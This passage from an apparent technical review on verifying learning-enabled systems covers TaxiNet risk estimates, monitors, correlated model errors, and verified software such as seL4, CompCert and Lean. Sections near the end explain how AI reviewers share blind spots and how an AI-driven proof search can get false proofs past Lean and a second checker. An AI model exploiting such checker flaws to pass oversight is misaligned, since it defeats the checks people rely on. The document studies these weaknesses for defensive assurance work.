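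TaxiNet correctly classified the heading as straight, left or right for about 70% of the images, but that figure gives little idea of how the aircraft behaves. The published probabilities and steering rules imply that an aircraft starting on the centre line has a probability of about 0.49 of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within ten steps, and about 0.75 within twenty. Much of this risk arises when the aircraft is on the right side and pointing further right. The network's answer then leads to the necessary left turn only 74% of the time, and any other command is an error. The network also often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, but on the centre line this only causes an unnecessary turn.

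These are estimates for a simplified model, not sound bounds, because the table comes from a finite set of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals to account for the limited sample. But the analysis assumes that conditions stay as they were in the images, and the model draws an image independently at every step, though a low sun that confuses the network in one image will probably confuse it in the next.

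The same problem affects the added safeguard, a check that accepts 82.1% of the images and has the system take a new picture after each rejection. If rejections were independent, three in a row would happen about 0.6% of the time. If the sun causes the rejections, three in a row could be almost as common as one.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) address part of this in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* by building a separate table for each lighting condition. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A pooled table matches neither condition and would greatly overstate accuracy for an aircraft that taxies only in the dark.

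They then join stretches of bright and dark taxiing. For each stretch, they calculate a list b of failure probabilities, one for each starting state, and a table A that shows where the surviving aircraft end up. Two stretches in a row have failure probabilities of

b₁ + A₁b₂.

This is exact within the model, because A₁ records the states in which the second stretch begins. For the TaxiNet figures above, it gives the 0.75 for twenty steps. Adding two ten-step results of 0.49 would give 0.98, and even that would assume that every aircraft starts the second stretch on the centre line. So composed bounds can be tight if the parts pass on enough information about the system's state. Watson and colleagues also derive bounds for cases where the order of the lighting conditions is unknown in advance.

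The taxiway study also has a version that needs no data about the network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) analysed only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and used a program to compute the least restrictive condition on the network's answers that guarantees safety. For instance, when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, three of the nine possible answers are acceptable, including two wrong ones, because all three lead to a left turn. The condition was small enough to read, with 7 states for a model with 99 and 301 states for a model with 92,709. The larger condition took 82 seconds to compute.

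A monitor can enforce this condition by stopping the aircraft as soon as the network gives an unacceptable answer. The model checker confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either safety rule in the model, however bad the network is. But the probability of a stop approaches 1 over a long run, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. In the small model, the monitor can infer the aircraft's true position from the earlier commands, so it intervenes exactly when the next command would cause an error. With the figures above, the probability of a stop within ten steps is therefore 0.49. Replacing every failure with a stop is acceptable for an aircraft on a taxiway, but it would not be acceptable for a power grid.

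| System | Evidence about the parts | Combined result | Test of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without sensor guarantees | Perception at least 92.55%, braking at least 99% (assumed) | At least 91.55% safe | None |
| Car with sensor guarantees | Perception at least 95.59%, braking at least 99% (assumed) | At least 94.59% safe | None |
| Drone | Proof for 53% of scenes, at least 99.60% in the others | At least 99.81% safe | At least 99.61%, with no failures in 1,752 flights |
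| Agent with waypoint | 200 sensor readings in each of 576 tiles | At least 58% successful | At least 99.47%, with no failures |
| TaxiNet | Heading correct in 70% of images | About 51% safe over ten steps (an estimate) | None |

Only the drone and waypoint agent experiments allow a direct comparison, and they gave opposite results. A proof removed part of the space that the drone tests had to cover, whereas the verifier for the waypoint agent had to allow for the worst case in hundreds of places at once.

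### Where independence matters

Whether components fail independently matters far more for backups than for components that must all work. Suppose two components each fail with probability 0.001. If the system needs both, its failure probability is about 0.002 when they fail independently and 0.001 when they always fail together. If the system needs only one, its failure probability is 0.000001 when they fail independently and 0.001 when they always fail together, which is a thousand times as high.

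*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies how to combine monitors that each estimate the probability that one assumption of a safety proof currently holds. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9. If the proof needs both, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.81. The true value can be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, so the error is small and usually on the safe side. If the proof needs only one of them, assuming independence gives 0.99, but the true value can be as low as 0.9, so the risk that neither holds may be ten times higher than calculated.

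The paper treats the assumptions as conditionally independent and suggests using copulas, functions that describe how several uncertain quantities vary together, to avoid this simplification. Fitting a copula is hard to do for rare failures, because engineers would need records of both assumptions failing at once, and such joint failures are even rarer than failures of either one alone.

If even a modest share of two safeguards' failures have a common cause, the safeguards fail together far more often than the 1/n² rate that Dalrymple and colleagues give for independent ones. For example, if each safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses and one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 10,000 uses instead of once in a million.

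The classic evidence of such overlaps comes from ordinary software. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran them all on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs are harder than others, and people who work separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

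AI models' errors appear to overlap at least as much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 failed on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had failed independently on half the questions, all 15 would have failed together on only 0.003%. Some shared failures could be mistakes in the answer key, but wrong reference answers would cause the same problem in a safety case.

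*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the errors are equally large, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces the mean squared error by only about 15%. The reduction would be about 53% with a correlation of 0.2 and 67% with independent errors.

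Models from different developers can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also finds that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even after accounting for shared features such as the developer. If this continues, better models will fail less often, but adding a second model will provide less protection.

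This matters for proposals in which one AI system checks another's specification or reviews its behaviour. If two reviewers each miss 1% of harmful histories, multiplying their miss rates gives 0.01%, but these measurements don't support that figure. Without data on how often both reviewers miss the same cases, the only sound bound for the pair is 1%, the same as for a single reviewer. Engineers can bring the bound closer to 0.01% only by measuring joint failures or by using checks that work in different ways, such as a physical limit on a power line alongside a language model.

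### What small systems leave open

None of the combined results accounts for the gap between the simulator and reality. Vin and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the simulated system, and they leave that gap to future work. They estimate v in the combined inequality but omit ε and η, so the drone's bound leaves out, for example, the risk of hitting a person standing by the wall.

The models are also tiny. The TaxiNet chain reaches only seven states before an error. Peper and colleagues call limited scalability the most obvious weakness of their method, which already needed about 16,000 transitions for an agent on a plane. Their second system is a toy car that has to climb a hill and gets its position from a camera image. They verified a success probability of 0.9991, but from starting states such as one in which the car was already about four steps from the goal and moving towards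 it at top speed. This result doesn't show that the bound stays useful over a long horizon.

Even the best of these bounds is weak by a safety regulator's standards. At a failure rate of 0.19% per flight, the most that bound allows, a drone flying once a day has about a 50% chance of failing within a year. Reaching the grid regulator's 0.1% per year with the same kind of evidence would require hundreds of times more simulation or a proof that covers nearly every scene.

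### What has to pass between the parts

In larger systems, the contracts for two parts may bound errors in different quantities. This problem hardly arises in these experiments, where the parts exchange a few numbers with a clear meaning. A forecaster's contract might cover average demand over an hour, while the controller's covers the highest demand in any five minutes. Both contracts could be true and specify an error of 200 megawatts, but the forecaster's guarantee wouldn't establish what the controller's contract assumes.

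*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, argues that such interfaces are now a central obstacle. Suppose a vision-language model turns a camera image into a list of objects and their relations, and a planner uses the list to decide how to drive. If the model leaves out a pedestrian, the planner can reason correctly from the list and still drive into someone. Checking the list's format would not reveal the omission. Software can also introduce errors by converting an uncertain observation ("probably a pedestrian") into a definite one, because the planner then can't account for the uncertainty.

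The agenda's remedy is for interfaces to pass each statement along with its uncertainty, the evidence for it, and the conditions under which it is valid, and for each conversion to preserve specified properties. Similarly, the taxiway calculation was exact because one stretch passed a full distribution over states to the next. But that distribution had only seven entries, and nobody has an equally complete description of what a language model passes to a planner. The agenda lists the necessary theory as missing, including rules for how uncertainty spreads across interfaces and for contracts about probabilistic perception.

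It also warns against merging proofs, test results and field observations into one confidence score. For example, the braking car's 94.59% depends on a test, a proof and an assumption about the brakes, and the number alone doesn't show which is weakest. But a regulator with a numerical limit still needs a total. ScenicProver's reasonable compromise is to print the total with the full list of evidence behind it, so readers can see the conflict between its two perception figures.

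Contracts are also supposed to make updates easier. If a new component satisfies the same contract as the old one, engineers shouldn't have to verify the rest of the system again. This works for contracts that hold in every state their assumptions allow, but it can fail for contracts that rest on test statistics, because those are averages over the situations the old system encountered. For example, if a new controller follows the car ahead more closely, the success rate measured for the perception system could no longer apply, even though the perception system hasn't changed.

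## The record of formally verified systems in use

Engineers have proved properties of real software that other people have since used, tested and attacked. The faults these people found show which parts of a guarantee tend to fail: the specification, the environment model (what the proof assumes about hardware, networks and other surroundings), the interface between verified and unverified code, and the verifier.

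### What a verified kernel still assumes

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and keeps programs apart. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, put its size at about 10,000 lines of C code, with a proof of about 480,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, and the proof took another 11. It shows that the code does what its specification prescribes, that programs can't exceed their access rights, and that the compiled version preserves the meaning of the C code.

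seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists everything else that must be true for the proofs to hold. About 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware must all work correctly, and devices that write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can escape. The developers know this is false because the model leaves out timing, so the proof doesn't rule out an attacker learning a secret by measuring how long an operation takes. The developers also say that they have not proved every property on every platform.

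Hardware can invalidate a guarantee proved about software, even if the software is perfect. In many memory chips, repeatedly reading the same row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2015, security researchers used an ordinary program to exploit this effect and take full control of a Linux computer. A program on seL4 that reads only its own memory obeys every rule in the proof. But if those reads flip a bit in the kernel's record of who may access what, the program could reach memory that should be closed to it.

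Cosmic rays, which the seL4 developers mention, can also flip bits. They strike at random, so engineers can measure how often they cause errors and include that rate in an error budget. But a Rowhammer attacker chooses which memory rows to read, so the rate of accidental errors can't be used to estimate the risk of an attack.

### Faults where verified code meets unverified code

CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code prescribes. In 2011, John Regehr and colleagues tested it and other compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports that eleven were in CompCert. Six of these silently produced wrong results because of mistakes in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Two more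 came from the processor model, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

CompCert's developers then fixed and verified the front end. The testers spent six processor-years on CompCert and could no longer find a wrong result. Regehr later ran a million random programs through each of two newer versions and again found no bugs. For each version, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at most three in a million such programs would reveal an error.

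That figure applies only to the kind of program the generator writes. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) found that most of CompCert's known bugs were in the last step, where unverified code expands the compiler's output and prints it as processor instructions. For example, it printed the arguments of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. On four processor families, a mistake in a memory-copying operation produced incorrect code without any warning. None of the problems they examined was in the verified parts.

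Some mistakes were harmless only by luck. CompCert's description of which registers certain operations overwrite was wrong on several processor families, but the compiler didn't keep lasting data in those registers. A programmer could have added a new optimisation, proved it correct using this description, and still ended up with a compiler that generates wrong code.

Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers. They searched for bugs in the underlying protocols for more than eight months and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's code handled each network read as a complete request, so a partial request could crash the server. It also discarded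 its old snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In Chapar, a duplicated network packet could make an old update overwrite a newer one.

Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. In one case, the failing code came from the verified part. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory while listing what that server had missed. The function was correct, but the proof covered only what it computed, not how much memory it needed.

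To see what the proofs had prevented, Fonseca and colleagues also examined a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. All four had protocol bugs, 12 in total. This is good evidence that the proofs help, although the researchers warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more users. But protocol bugs were only 2% of the 555 bugs in the sample. About 70% were in management tools and data storage, which a proof of the protocol would not cover.

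### Specifications that allow the wrong thing

IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. The original program did filter them, so its users would not have noticed the gap. The developers didn't consider the gap a bug, because they didn't understand the guarantee to include exactly-once execution. Chapar had a more obvious mistake, a check that could never fail because it tested a condition the program had already established.

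The best evidence from deliberate attacks comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. At the start, professional hackers spent six weeks on each of the programme's vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They could take over a quadcopter in flight. Researchers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of "high-assurance" code and proved, among other things, that it ignores any message without valid credentials. The hackers spent another six weeks on the quadcopter with full access to the source code and could not break in.

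In the next round, the hackers received administrator rights on a Linux system aboard the quadcopter, which seL4 separated from the flight software. They destroyed the camera application during a flight, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. Gernot (2021) reported that hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference also failed to defeat it.

The attack team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), says the vehicles had an unprecedented level of security against many kinds of attack but still had vulnerabilities. DARPA (2025) also acknowledges that the exercises exposed weaknesses. One air vehicle could violate its geofence, the boundary of its permitted flight area. Fisher and colleagues write that the programme's helicopter had geofencing software with a proof of functional correctness, so such a proof evidently doesn't establish that the software's rules are the right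 ones.

A ground vehicle could be made to hit obstacles because of a poor model of how quickly it slows down. Draper Laboratory calls this a specification weakness, but in the combined inequality it would be a world-model error. Other vulnerabilities were in communications, much of which the programme had excluded from its scope, or arose because non-experts misunderstood what the tools guaranteed.

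### False proofs that pass the checker

The remaining three bugs in the study by Fonseca and colleagues were in verification tools. If IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover in the distributed package did crash because it came with incompatible libraries. The faults were in the software around the prover, not in its reasoning.

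Faults also occur in the core of proof checkers. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an estimate of about one critical bug a year in Coq, the checker that CompCert relies on. They think honest programmers are very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident and believe a false theorem as a result. This argument is convincing for people writing proofs by hand, but not for a search that tries many proofs and keeps any that pass.

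Several people found ways to make Lean accept false proofs in 2026. Patrick Hulin, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), exploiting the bug required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. The bug didn't affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs that might have been written to deceive.

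Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and Lean's developers published a fix an hour after his report, according to skybrian's post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

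This bug could get past comparator. According to the notes for the repaired version (Lean, 2026), nanoda didn't share the bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited a different bug in nanoda. Even if two checkers fail independently, a search for proofs that pass both can find one of the rare false proofs that do, and that proof can then be submitted every time. A second checker is still worth having, because later Lean release notes describe soundness bugs that affected comparator only when it ran without an external checker.

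In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean would mark a nonsensical proof as correct because of an error in a function that cuts up text. The function was outside the kernel, and the error affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. An earlier Hacker News discussion (2026) was about a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software that compiled Lean programs need to run. That error could undermine a verified program even if the kernel had checked its proof correctly.

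The false theorems came from proofs that exploited specific faults, so they give no reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs, but they are a concern if a gatekeeper is supposed to accept whatever a capable AI system can get past the checker.

### What the counts can support

| Evidence | Specification | Environment model | Interface | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
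| CompCert, tests of 2011 (8 of 11 bugs) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| HACMS, examples from the final report | 1 | 1 | No count | No count |
| Lean and nanoda, July to September 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The categories in the columns overlap. Some of the 11 interface bugs in the first row arose because developers assumed a reliable network or enough memory, so they could also count as errors in the environment model.

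In the first row, 11 of the 16 bugs (69%) are at the interface. The bugs are not a random sample, but if they were, the 95% confidence interval for this share would run from 41% to 89%, and finding no protocol bugs would be compatible with a true protocol share of up to 17%. Eight of the 11 interface bugs were in Verdi, and none were in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components. The number of interface bugs therefore probably depends on how much code the developers leave outside the proof.

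The counts also depend on what people looked for. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications. HACMS excluded attacks on hardware, so Rowhammer could not have appeared in its results. The Lean row partly reflects how actively people now search for such bugs with AI. Specification errors are probably underreported because they are less obvious than a server crash. For example, a rule that omits a hospital's power cable produces no error message.

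There are also few verified systems to study. Fisher and colleagues list eight and describe all but seL4 and CompCert as research prototypes. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) notes that people still disagree considerably about how practical formal verification is.

For ordinary software, the record supports the conclusion that verified parts fail much less often than the assumptions and code around them, but it doesn't provide a yearly failure rate. It is also weak evidence about a power grid, whose environment is much harder to model than a processor.

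### Loosened bounds and void ones

Some errors make a bound larger, while others leave no bound at all. Suppose a proof relies on an assumption A, such as "memory keeps what the program writes". It shows that the probability of A holding *and* harm occurring is at most v. Harm can also occur when A fails, so

P(harm) ≤ v + P(A fails).

If engineers have an upper limit for the last term, a failure of A only loosens the guarantee. For the grid, v was 0.000001 per day, so if random memory errors occur with a probability of at most 0.0000002 per day, the sum is at most 0.0000012 per day. But if the engineers simply assumed A and it is false, the proof is still correct but doesn't limit the probability of harm on this machine.

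The ε in the combined inequality is a budget of this kind for disagreements between the model and the world, but the engineers can still be wrong about it. If they claim an ε of 0.0001 and the true value is 0.0002, the correct bound is about twice as large for short horizons. If they have no upper limit on the true value, they can't calculate a corrected bound.

P(A fails) is a frequency for memory errors, but not for a permanent flaw. A proof checker either accepted a false proof or didn't, so any probability that it did expresses the analysts' confidence and belongs in δ. If they are 99.9% sure that the checker made no such mistake and they combine everything into one figure, the remaining 0.1% uses up the grid regulator's whole yearly limit.

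A system may still be safe even if its guarantee is void. As Fonseca and colleagues explain, a verified component can violate a verified property only if the program has a bug and the specification or verifier has a matching bug. IronFleet, for example, handled duplicates correctly even though its specification was incomplete. The need for two matching bugs provides less protection when an AI system has optimised the program to pass the check.

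Engineers can sometimes make an error harmless by designing tools to fail safely. If the build tool reports failure whenever the prover crashes, a crash delays the work but can't void the guarantee. Similarly, when CompCert prints a malformed instruction, the next tool in the chain rejects it.

### When proofs are cheap and specifications are not

Most of the effort in verification used to go into proofs, which took 11 person-years for seL4. AI systems can now write many such proofs, but people still have to audit the specifications and assumptions, as ARIA's 2026 thesis points out. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases that the rules handle badly. It also wants a regulator to be able to confirm that a proof applies to the system in use.

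AI can also write the specifications, but a proof checker can't verify that a formal rule means what people intended. Chapar's useless check was a well-formed statement that was always true, so any checker would accept it. Someone has to compare the formal rule with the original requirement to find translation errors.

The permissible error rate is very low. Suppose an AI model translates 200 safety requirements for the grid and gets each one wrong with probability 1%. On average, two translations will be wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is only about 13%. To get 99% confidence in the whole set from the union bound, the error rate per requirement must be at most 0.005%. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check 60,000 comparable translations without finding an error to establish that rate with 95% confidence. A second AI model could do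 some of the checking, but both models may misread the same requirements. Checking translations also doesn't account for requirements that nobody wrote down.

Some tests of specifications become more practical when proofs take little effort. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables small parts of a program at random and checks whether the result still passes verification. If it does, the specification doesn't require the disabled behaviour. The tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts, respectively, on three IronFleet functions to find the missing exactly-once rule. Thousands of attempts per function are practical if each check takes little effort.

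Another test is to prove consequences of the specification that a person can recognise as wrong. The researchers combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could take the counter to any value. A counter should not behave this way, so the proof exposed the gap without anyone running the server.

Both tests work only if someone has represented the relevant behaviour. If the grid's dispatch program happens to protect the hospital, disabling that part will show that the rules don't require it. But neither test will reveal the omission if the program ignores the hospital too.
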